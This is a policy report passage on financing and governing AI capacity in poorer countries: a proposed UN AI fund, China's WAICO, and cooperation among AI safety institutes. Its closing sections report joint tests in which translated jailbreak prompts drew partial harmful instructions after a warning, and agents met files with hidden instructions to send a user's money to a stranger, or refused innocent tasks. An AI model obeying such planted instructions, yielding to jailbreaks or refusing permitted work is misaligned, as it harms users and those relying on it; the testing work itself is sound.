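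A steering committee, including donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipient countries, would make the operational decisions. A separate administrator would handle the accounts. Independent technical panels would assess proposals before the fund invested. Smaller donors and civil society organizations would have an advisory group, which Guterres wants to protect from excessive commercial influence.

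Guterres based much of this design on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. That fund pays in stages, releasing each new payment only if the country has met agreed targets and spent earlier money properly. National committees write the programmes, independent experts review them, and an inspector general investigates misuse. An AI fund might, for example, pay a government one instalment to hire staff and the next after they had completed training.

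Payment on results lets donors withhold money if a country misses its targets, but it can be hard on the poorest governments, which may need money before they can produce any results. The report also allows for ordinary grants, which suit such countries better because they can plan around a known sum. It does not specify how much of the fund would go to each, or who would decide that a country had missed a target. The lack of a named decision-maker matters more, because recipients would sit on the steering committee and might be reluctant to punish one another.

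### Where the money could come from

Guterres expects governments and foundations to provide most of the money. Since aid budgets are shrinking, he also lists several less usual sources.

One funding option is a voluntary contribution by big technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one. The report cites as a precedent Unitaid, a global health agency that has collected over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would need more than 20 years to raise $3 billion, but Guterres wants to spend the money in two to four years.

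The fund could also borrow against future donations. Donor governments would make legally binding promises to pay over many years, and the fund would sell bonds backed by those promises to get the cash at once. Vaccine bonds work this way, and they nearly doubled the budget of the vaccine alliance Gavi in their first five years. An AI fund would benefit from binding promises because a new government in a donor country could not simply cancel them. But donors might still be paying for chips long after they were obsolete, so bonds would be better suited to funding training, institutions and buildings.

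Creditor countries could also cancel debt if the debtor spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity. The fund could ask digital-asset exchanges for small contributions, or combine its grants with loans from development banks.

All of these depend on somebody volunteering. In A/79/966, Guterres complained that other AI initiatives, including a $60 billion fund announced for Africa, often lacked a clear source of money. Almost 17 months later, his own fund lacked one too. The $3 billion sum is not large by the industry's standards. It is about 1.2% of venture capital investment in AI in 2025, which a white paper cited in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* put at $258.7 billion. The same white paper estimated that less than 1% of AI investment is for social impact.

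### What each country would get

The fund's likely recipients are mostly least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states, as classified by the UN. The report counts 92 of these "vulnerable" states. The 48 outside Africa might get nothing even if the African fund covered its whole continent. The table divides the UN fund equally among countries and ignores running costs. It includes a hypothetical group of 30 countries because the report promises help only to "a cohort" and doesn't specify its size.

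| Countries sharing the fund | From $1 billion | From $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 vulnerable states | $10.9 million each | $32.6 million each |
| The 48 outside Africa | $20.8 million each | $62.5 million each |
| A first group of 30 | $33.3 million each | $100 million each |

If all 92 countries took part, each would receive between $2.7 million a year (from $1 billion over four years) and $16.3 million a year (from $3 billion over two). This would buy very little computing. A typical 100-megawatt American data centre costs about $10 billion, some 300 times the largest grant in the table's top row.

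A small regulator costs much less. A country that received $32.6 million over four years and spent a tenth of it on AI oversight would have about $815,000 a year, enough for ten specialists at an assumed cost of $80,000 each. With the smaller fund, it could afford three. Ten specialists could make a real difference in a ministry that has none, so the fund's limited size is a much more serious problem for its computing plans than for governance. However, the report does not reserve any share for oversight, and a minister may well prefer to open a new computing centre.

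### Few of the recipients host large data centres

Malaysia, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Brazil and South Korea have built or announced some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China. None of them belongs to any of the three vulnerable categories, so they would be unlikely to receive money in the fund's first years. Some might be donors. The Emirates already runs an AI development initiative for Africa, according to Gulf News, and in September 2026 it hosted a meeting at its UN mission on financing AI in poorer countries. G42 was among the participants.

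This order of priorities makes sense for a fund meant to reduce inequality, but it leaves out countries where weak oversight could matter most to outsiders. In late 2026 Malaysia had one of the world's largest AI campuses, but its trade minister did not know who was importing the chips. Guterres's tiers would not easily reveal such a problem because they combine computing, data, skills, strategy and the size of the digital economy into one ranking. A country can score well on computing that foreign companies own even if its regulators know almost nothing about it. A separate measure of governance capacity would show that Malaysia needs help with inspection more than with chips.

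The UN plan (A/79/966) could still help hosts through a platform where funders would coordinate their work and a scheme for matching donated services with countries that need them. Both would cover tiers 2 and 3 as well as the poorest countries. Malaysia, for example, could use the matching scheme to ask for experts in tracking chips without taking money from a poorer country.

Countries can also become hosts quickly. The Johor campus grew seventeenfold in 21 months, a shorter time than any period Guterres proposed for the fund. A government with trained officials would be better prepared if a developer proposed a large site. Still, most tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and will not attract such a site soon.

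Participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, companies and foundations provide basic computing power through regional pools of AI chips, Xinhua reported. This would directly create new host countries. Each host would control the building and electricity for its pool, and its neighbours would depend on its laws and inspectors. Those neighbours would therefore have good reason to demand joint rules on access before anyone chose the site.

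The pools would also need chips, probably American ones. Malaysia and Brazil are among the more obvious sites for regional pools in Southeast Asia and Latin America, but under the November 2026 rule, a pool in either country would probably need permission from BIS, even if dozens of governments had paid for it.

### What the fund would do for safety

Most of the fund's purposes concern access to AI. In New Delhi, Guterres listed "skills, data, affordable computing power, and inclusive ecosystems". His report A/79/966 also includes training for legislators and regulators, so that they can write laws and industry guidelines that take account of risks and human rights. However, he does not propose in the report testing models before release, requiring companies to report incidents or inspecting data centres, and he does not address the diversion of chips.

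By the time of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres was putting more emphasis on testing. In his opening speech, described in ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026), he said countries need to be able to check whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. He cited a brief on AI capacity that the UN's scientific panel had published the day before. AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. Gulf News cites a Gates Foundation report in which leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba.

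Testing AI models in the recipients' languages would suit the fund well. A small team could translate a set of ordinary and dangerous requests, give them to a model, and have native speakers compare the answers with the model's answers in English. This needs little computing, and the recipient countries have the native speakers. The results would be useful elsewhere, since a weakness in a model's safety training can affect anyone who knows the language. Such tests would not reveal who rents a data centre or what a company is training there.

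Guterres recommends an annual public report on changes in AI capability, use and development results, and independent evaluations of the fund's projects while they are under way. The milestones he suggests for debt cancellation indicate what evaluators might count.

| Milestone | What an evaluator could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Install a minimum amount of computing | Equipment, running hours | Whether users follow any safety rules |
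| Train a set number of AI professionals | Attendance, exam results | Whether they stay, and whether any work for a regulator |
| Adopt a national AI strategy by a deadline | The published document | Whether officials carry it out |

A government could meet all three without enforcing a rule. The fund could instead pay for results closer to oversight, such as a published test of a model that a ministry uses. Publishing each country's accounts would also help. Guterres wants the fund's contributions and decisions to be public but recommends financial reporting only in total, which would make it hard for outsiders to trace what a particular government spent.

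### The network of AI centres

The plan's proposed network of AI centres has advanced further than the fund. In A/79/966, Guterres invited governments to set up centres for exchange and cooperation on AI and offer them to a UN-supported network. Universities, companies and governments could provide courses, expertise or computing time through the network. By February 2026, enough governments had responded that he welcomed the formation of a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. By November, it had 27 centres in five regions (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)).

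The network could grow without the fund because its members offer their own centres. Countries need not be poor to join, so one with large data centres can join to teach, to learn or both. This makes the network a more natural place than the fund for officials from Johor and Abu Dhabi to compare inspection methods.

The network's results so far are hard to judge. ABC Color and WAM report the number of centres that Guterres gave at Bridgetown, but not how many officials have been trained or systems tested. The United Nations report offers one encouraging precedent from outside the network, a German programme that teaches officials to assess AI systems and write rules for public purchasing. The report says more than 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". That figure is difficult to interpret because national strategies are adopted by governments rather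 than individual trainees, and some of those governments would have adopted one without the programme.

A network of donated help also lets donors decide much of what is offered. A centre may teach the methods or recommend the products its own government favours. The UN could reduce this problem by publishing the course material and letting recipients choose among centres.

### The framework proposed at Bridgetown

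Alongside the fund, Guterres is asking for common rules. At Bridgetown he called on states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). According to UN News, it would cover:

- shared safety measures, standards and approaches to testing
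- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models
- support for countries that cannot carry out these measures alone.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, explained the idea before the summit in an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, published in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* (Goldberg, 2026). Gill said countries would make their own choices rather than follow uniform global regulation, but they would use the same terms for risks, run comparable evaluations, and share information about serious incidents and near misses. They would also decide how to handle the risks that remain, perhaps through insurance or by preparing public services for failures.

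Stronger national evaluation would probably be the most expensive demand for a host country to meet. The country would need staff who can test models and a law that gives them access. Incident reporting would also need a law requiring operators to report, since a ministry cannot share what companies do not tell it. The gap between countries is large in related fields. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Gill noted that rich countries have 500 incident response teams while low-income countries have six.

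"Independent oversight" is the least developed part of the proposal. Guterres has not specified who would do it, what access they would have or what would happen after a bad result. Useful oversight would need evaluators appointed by neither the developer nor the host government, access to the model itself, and freedom to publish. The scientific panel's 40 independent experts could advise on methods, but the published calls do not give the panel power to enter a data centre or demand a model.

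In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggested a testing framework for the most advanced models as a more concrete starting point. Regulators and the scientific panel would write it together, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. At the first Global Dialogue in July, a co-chair of one session argued that the world has enough AI principles and needs "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to a United Nations transcript.

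Stargate UAE illustrates the difficulty. Emirati officials could invite UN evaluators onto the campus, but American companies would run the main AI systems there, and the evaluators would need those companies' cooperation to examine a model. The UAE could legally require companies operating on its territory to grant access, but this could cause a dispute with the United States, and the UAE has not publicly offered to do it. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) describes the Emirati minister's remarks on languages, education, national AI models and heritage, but does not mention inspections or data centres.

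The framework is not yet binding. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome for Bridgetown, and Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. He listed occasions to take it further in 2027, including the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December, just after Guterres's one-year deadline.

Smaller groups have also issued calls for AI safety. President Emmanuel Macron said at the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Another 32 states and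 the European Commission have signed a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced AI.

### Legitimacy, reach and neutrality

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. A host government may also find it easier to admit inspectors under UN rules it helped to write than under an agreement with one powerful supplier. The UN also reaches countries that the chip deals leave out. The July Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*), and Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Participation is far from implementation, but UN agencies have offices and staff in many of these countries and could help deliver training.

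Neutrality is perhaps the UN's clearest advantage over the American AI Exports Program. The UN has no chips or models to sell, so it could fund a regulator who then rejects an American or a Chinese product. Its plan for donated services would weaken this advantage. In A/79/966, Guterres suggests that companies could provide services cheaply and in return gain access to new markets and skilled workers. A ministry that received cheap computing credits on these terms would have much the same conflict of interest as one that took purchasing advice from a supplier. The steering committee could exclude companies from any programme that trains their regulators, but the report does not propose this.

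### Money, consent and leverage

The most immediate objection to the fund is its lack of pledges. The United States has its own programme and opposes anything resembling a world regulator. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi, as Dawn reported. In September he told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China has been promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organisation and may prefer to spend its money there.

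The fund could start without either country. Twenty donors giving $50 million each would reach the lower figure of $1 billion, and a programme limited to training regulators and testing models could begin with much less. A voluntary fund for courses also does not amount to global governance. These arguments have been available since July 2025, but they have not yet led to a public pledge.

UN procedures are also slow. The fund still had no governing body at the Bridgetown summit, twenty-six months after the Global Digital Compact. BIS changed the terms for chip exports to Malaysia in three days, though it could act alone under existing powers, while the UN needs many governments to agree. The voluntary parts can move faster than the rest, as the growth of the network suggests. A framework with real inspections would be slower, because each host would have to consent to them and most would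 need new laws.

The UN's weak bargaining power would be harder to fix, because it depends on how much a host needs the fund's money. The next instalment of a $33 million grant might be enough to persuade a poor ministry to keep a promise, but it is trivial to a government whose companies are buying chips worth billions. The fund is also not backed by a treaty, unlike the ozone fund, which pays developing countries to meet obligations they have accepted.

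The fund can still help hosts that want better oversight but do not know how to provide it. Malaysian officials, for example, already plan to register chips and would presumably welcome technical guidance. Pressure on reluctant hosts and companies would have to come from markets. At Bridgetown, Macron argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. Losing that access would cost a developer far more than losing a grant. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants small states to have an emergency "kill switch" for the AI models they buy. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Barbados is too small a market to insist on this alone, but a developer would find it harder to refuse if several dozen governments put the same clause in their contracts.

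## China's training programmes and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

China gives AI assistance through courses for foreign officials, and it has founded an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), to expand this work. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and 38 had signed by November. Unlike the proposed UN fund, WAICO has a sponsor with its own AI models, chips and training institutes. Chinese officials mostly promise access to AI, and they present the lack of conditions as an advantage.

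### Courses for foreign officials

China proposed an action plan for AI capacity-building in 2024 and has since sought support for it in regional groups. In September 2025, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security and economic bloc, welcomed what appears to be this plan in a joint statement on AI (summarised in gmt8press, 2025). Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names nine governments behind the statement, all of which joined the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) within a year. India, also an SCO member, was not among the nine.

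Fudan University in Shanghai runs some of the courses through its Global AI Innovation Governance Centre, which opened in July 2025. According to the university's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026), the centre has developed training on AI ethics, safety governance and international cooperation for mid-level and senior officials, researchers and business people from developing countries. A Fudan vice-president taught at the third seminar on AI capacity-building in October 2025. The centre also hosts visiting scholars and has taught a course on industrial uses of AI for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

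These courses cover more governance than the US Tech Corps, whose example assignments are about using AI. However, Fudan's account does not give the length of the seminars, the number of graduates or what they did afterwards, and it does not mention lessons on inspecting a data centre. China could also teach from its domestic experience. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) cites Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and assessing its safety. Learning how Chinese regulators apply those rules would be more practical for visiting officials than learning a set of principles.

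The programme is about to grow. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, along with centres for applying AI, in cooperation with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union (Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*). The American Tech Corps has the same maximum size, 5,000 people over five years, but the plan is to send volunteers abroad rather than train foreigners. If China divided its places equally among 130 developing countries, each would get about eight a year. Eight trained officials could staff a small AI office, but only if their government sent people who work on regulation and then kept them in the job.

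Xi's pledge, as reported, does not require anyone to buy Chinese chips, data centres or models, and China may not need such a clause. Many of its best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and analysts interviewed by Reuters expect Beijing to use cheap and open models to gain influence. An official who has practised on a Chinese model may well recommend it later. But free downloads give China little power to enforce safety rules, because China cannot take back the copies if a government ignores the rules.

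### What the WAICO agreement provides

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing a year later, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The fullest official summary in English is *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. CCTV's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) adds the organisation's work plan. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's technical functions.

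| Question | What the official summaries and reports establish |
|---|---|
| Legal status | An independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai |
| Purpose | International cooperation on AI and its governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction |
| Functions | Training, joint research, harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, supporting open-source AI |
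| Organs and voting | The agreement covers both, but the summaries do not describe them |
| Funding | Not mentioned |
| Duty to report or accept review | Not mentioned |
| Entry into force | Possibly 26 November 2026 |

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, and a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to do so (Yicai, 2026). The Russian government accepted it later that month, and Vesti reported that Russia would notify China of its acceptance. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's resolution, so it may have confused the two. A treaty among 38 countries would need an unusually low ratification threshold to take effect only about three weeks after China's ratification.

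Klerk.ru also reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. That makes WAICO more open than the Emirati chip deal, whose main documents remain secret. But a member's officials would need to read the clauses on voting and funding closely, because the official publicity doesn't discuss them.

CCTV reports that WAICO has three priorities. The first is capacity-building, through policy exchanges, training and joint research. The second is matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and helping members apply it in their industries. The third is supporting the United Nations, including its development goals and the Global Digital Compact. None involves testing models before release, reporting incidents or inspecting data centres. Mail.ru's summary of Kazakhstan's draft decision to join also mentions common approaches to governance and safe development. It limits these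 to civilian AI, so military systems appear to be outside WAICO's remit.

WAICO was still not operating in early November, so any training before then came from China or another member. The foreign ministry spokesman said on 9 November that China was working to get the organisation running and would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries.

### Which hosts have joined

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists all 29 original signatories. It is an unusual source for a treaty's membership, but its list matches Reuters' count of 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026)). The two lists account for 37 of the 38 founding members.

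Apart from China, Malaysia is the most important host on these lists because of its Johor campus, and Brazil has large projects planned. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea and Canada also have large plans but are not among the 37.

Three of the five countries on BIS's list of higher diversion risks (Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil) are WAICO members, but there is little good evidence that the November rule punishes them for joining. The rule also covers Singapore and Thailand, which are not among the 37 named members, and the list does not include Kazakhstan or Vietnam, which joined. BIS's stated reason, the risk of diversion, better explains the choice of Malaysia and Singapore.

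WAICO could help Malaysia learn which Chinese companies rent computing in Johor, a use its founders have not advertised. Malaysian officials do not have this information and have so far tried to get it from Washington and from data-centre operators. A body with China and Malaysia as members could arrange for Chinese firms to disclose their foreign data-centre contracts to the host country's regulator. China would probably object if Malaysia then passed the information to BIS, so the two governments would first have to agree on who could see it.

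### Does WAICO work like a pooled fund?

WAICO is multilateral in legal form. Its members are to act on the principle of sovereign equality, and the agreement contains rules for making decisions. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and acts as depositary, keeping the treaty and receiving notices of acceptance. These roles are not unusual. The World Bank, for example, is based in Washington, and its staff can still advise countries not to depend on a single supplier.

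The source of the money is a better test of whether the training is bilateral or multilateral, and Xi announced the 5,000 places as a Chinese pledge. If Chinese ministries choose the trainees and Chinese universities teach them, the assistance is bilateral even if the certificates carry WAICO's name. It would be closer to pooled assistance if members approved a common budget and the secretariat could hire an institute from another country, such as Brazil, to teach the course.

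Equal votes would only partly solve the problem. Suppose each of the 38 members had one vote but China paid 90% of the budget voluntarily. The other 37 could outvote China on a training programme, and China could then reduce its next contribution. To limit this power, the organisation would need compulsory contributions or several other large donors. Russia could perhaps be one, but many of the African members will be seeking funding themselves.

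So far, WAICO most resembles an earmarked programme run by its main donor. That could change, since a permanent organisation acquires its own staff and procedures, and China would find it awkward to overrule them in front of 37 governments it had promised to treat as equals. Fudan's centre has already shared leadership with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries in preparing the UN-backed network of AI centres, and it ran the planning for the network's provisional secretariat and detailed rules. That gave a Chinese institution a large say in how the network works, but under UN sponsorship and with partners that could object.

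### Equality, influence and safety

Chinese officials argue that WAICO gives developing countries a say in decisions that a few rich countries and companies now make. At a government press conference in June, reported by CGTN (2026), they described it as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. They say that members remain free to work with anyone else and will face no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

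Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes support from President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who thought WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI, and from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Guterres, a guest at the launch, gave rather mild praise, calling WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. UN News' *Guterres* (2026), an account of the same speech, does not mention WAICO and concentrates on Guterres's plans for a UN network and fund.

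The summaries support the Chinese claim about conditions fairly well, since they mention no duty to change a law, exclude a supplier or admit an inspector. The claim about equality is harder to accept without seeing the voting and budget rules. Kazakhstan's government presumably found the rules acceptable, but its public consultation on joining ended on 15 July, the day before the signing, which left little time for anyone to object.

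Critics see WAICO mainly as a way for China to gain influence. According to Financial Express, analysts interviewed by Reuters think Beijing wants to write rules for AI as well as sell it, and to offer developing countries an alternative to American chips, cloud services and models. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law, compares the wider rivalry with that between the United States and the Soviet Union. The work plan gives the critics some support, because an organisation that matches suppliers with buyers and is based in a leading supplier's country will probably generate business for that supplier. The United States pursues the same aim more openly through its American AI Exports Program.

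The criticism of WAICO's safety content is stronger. The organisation lists "safe" among its purposes, but nobody has announced a test, a deadline or a consequence for governments that ignore safety. Even Zeng and colleagues, writing for the China-based World Internet Conference, wanted a global system with clear responsibilities and real authority. WAICO's work on technical standards could eventually help, since members could agree on a common method for testing models or recording incidents. So far, members have promised too little about safety for anyone to verify compliance.

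WAICO imposes no conditions on governments, which makes it attractive to them but also unlikely to change how they regulate AI. Ministers who already want better oversight may learn something useful from its courses, but others can attend without changing their policies.

### When a host can choose

A host with several possible providers can compare prices and is less vulnerable if one of them cuts it off. Financial Express reported that the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest AI models in June 2026, and that Anthropic said it had to restrict access. A ministry that had built a service on those models would have benefited from an alternative. Many governments already accept help from more than one side. Fudan names 12 countries with institutions that signed the UN-backed network's framework in July, and eight of those countries are also WAICO members.

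Choice weakens each provider's conditions because a host has less to lose. The inequality for when a host keeps its promise can include this effect:

*d* × *w* × *B* × (1 − *s*) > *G*

As before, the left-hand side is the host's expected loss from cheating, and *G* is its gain. The new term, *s*, is the share of the lost benefit that a rival could replace. In the earlier hypothetical example, a host was waiting for $10 billion worth of chips, faced a 50% chance of detection and could gain $1.2 billion by cheating.

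| Share a rival could replace (*s*) | Expected loss if the provider withdraws 40% of the time | Expected loss if it withdraws 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.0bn | $1.5bn |
| 20% | $1.6bn | $1.2bn |
| 40% | $1.2bn | $0.9bn |
| 60% | $0.8bn | $0.6bn |

In both columns, the host keeps its promise if there is no rival provider and breaks it if a rival could replace 60% of the benefit. The second column is there because competition can also make the provider more lenient. An American official who fears that Abu Dhabi will turn to Huawei has a reason to overlook a small breach. If this lowers the chance of withdrawal from 40% to 30%, the host gains from cheating when a rival could replace just over a fifth of the benefit.

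For advanced chips, *s* is probably still low, since hosts continue to accept American conditions to get Nvidia chips. Malaysia is a member of WAICO, but the November rule still applied to it, and its trade minister responded by asking Washington for help with enforcement. For models, *s* is much higher, because a government or company that dislikes an American developer's terms can download a Chinese model. Competition between providers therefore threatens conditions on model safety more than conditions on chip security.

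The United States usually responds by making hosts choose between it and China. G42 had to give up its Huawei equipment and Chinese holdings to satisfy American officials, and Chinese companies cannot join the consortia in the American export programme. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group for trusted supply chains in minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, which India joined in February 2026. Exclusive terms reduce *s*, since a host that has removed its Chinese equipment cannot quickly return to it. They also have a disadvantage for the United States, because some countries will refuse to choose and buy from China instead.

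A host could use the rivalry between the United States and China to get better oversight. Brazil, for example, could buy only from suppliers that agreed to fund independent tests of their models in Portuguese. Neither government could easily object if the same rule applied to both countries' companies. But a minister who can make only a few demands may prefer to ask for cheaper chips, and a small country has less to bargain with than Brazil. If the United States and China both asked for the same minimum safety measures, a host could not avoid them by switching from one to the other.

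## Agreements and joint tests among AI safety institutes

If several suppliers are to share a minimum safety standard, governments need tests that they can all run in the same way. AI safety institutes, some now called security institutes, are developing such tests. These government bodies test advanced AI models, study how to test them better and write guidance for others. Ten belong to an international network, and some also work in pairs.

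In most tests, staff choose a kind of harm, write requests or tasks that might lead a model to cause it, run them on the model and score the results. Helping governments run these tests is the form of assistance most directly related to model safety, because a government whose officials cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's claims about its safety.

### From the Seoul statement to the current network

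Ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI safety science at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) expresses their "shared ambition" to develop an international network. It lists steps that they "may" take, such as creating tests together and monitoring safety incidents, and says they would share information about models only "as appropriate". It is not a treaty and sets no budget, deadline or penalty.

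The network started in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but did not become separate members. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members.

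The network's name and emphasis have changed more than its membership. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. Six months later the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain had taken over as coordinator. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

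In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), for outside testers without extensive experience. It explains how to decide what to measure, choose among existing tests, draw out a model's full ability and check the scoring. A new institute could use it to run a sound first test. But the guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of models' abilities. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, and the interpretation of results, all of which a regulator would soon need. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

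### What the two-party agreements provide

The United Kingdom and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The European Union's AI Office and the US institute announced similar cooperation that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here's what should happen next*. Neither arrangement gives a third country any right to models, test results or staff.

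The British-American agreement helped the US institute. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the British staff shared their results with the Americans, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The US institute did not sign its own access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until that August, and those agreements are not legally binding either.

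Institutes can share what they know, but companies own the most advanced models, and in 2026 the US government interrupted the British institute's access to them. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute, and Anthropic stopped a British review of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Washington reversed the request in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes the reversal as permission for developers to give early access, so it does not oblige them to. Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

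Britain has the best-funded institute of this kind and a formal partnership with the American one. A host such as Malaysia, which has neither, can hardly count on testing American models before their release. It could more easily copy the cooperation between Singapore and South Korea, which needed no unreleased models. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), their institutes tested whether AI agents leak confidential data during 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. Each institute developed scenarios, software tools and scoring rules, which they combined in one test. Both could therefore learn how the other builds tests, as well as the results.

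### Three joint tests

The whole network has published three joint exercises. The organisers cared more about finding good methods than about ranking models, and they anonymised most of the scores.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members with a recorded role | 3 | 10 | 9, without the United States |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language test | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
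| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | Three existing sets of test questions | More than 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language, 119 hacking tasks |

In the pilot, the American institute found that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold up in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The institutes translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran them on both models. A third model then judged each answer, and native speakers checked its judgements.

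The native speakers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were usually slightly worse than those in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. A common failure was to begin with a warning and then supply part of the harmful instructions. The AI judge often missed this because it gave the model credit for the warning. It disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones.

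The third exercise, reported in Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested AI agents that could use software tools. Some tasks were explicit requests for help with a crime. Others were harmless requests with a hidden trap, such as a file containing an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. One of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%.

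An agent could fail these tests without causing harm, either by refusing an innocent task or by being unable to complete it. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. With only 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about eight percentage points either way, so most differences between languages could be noise.

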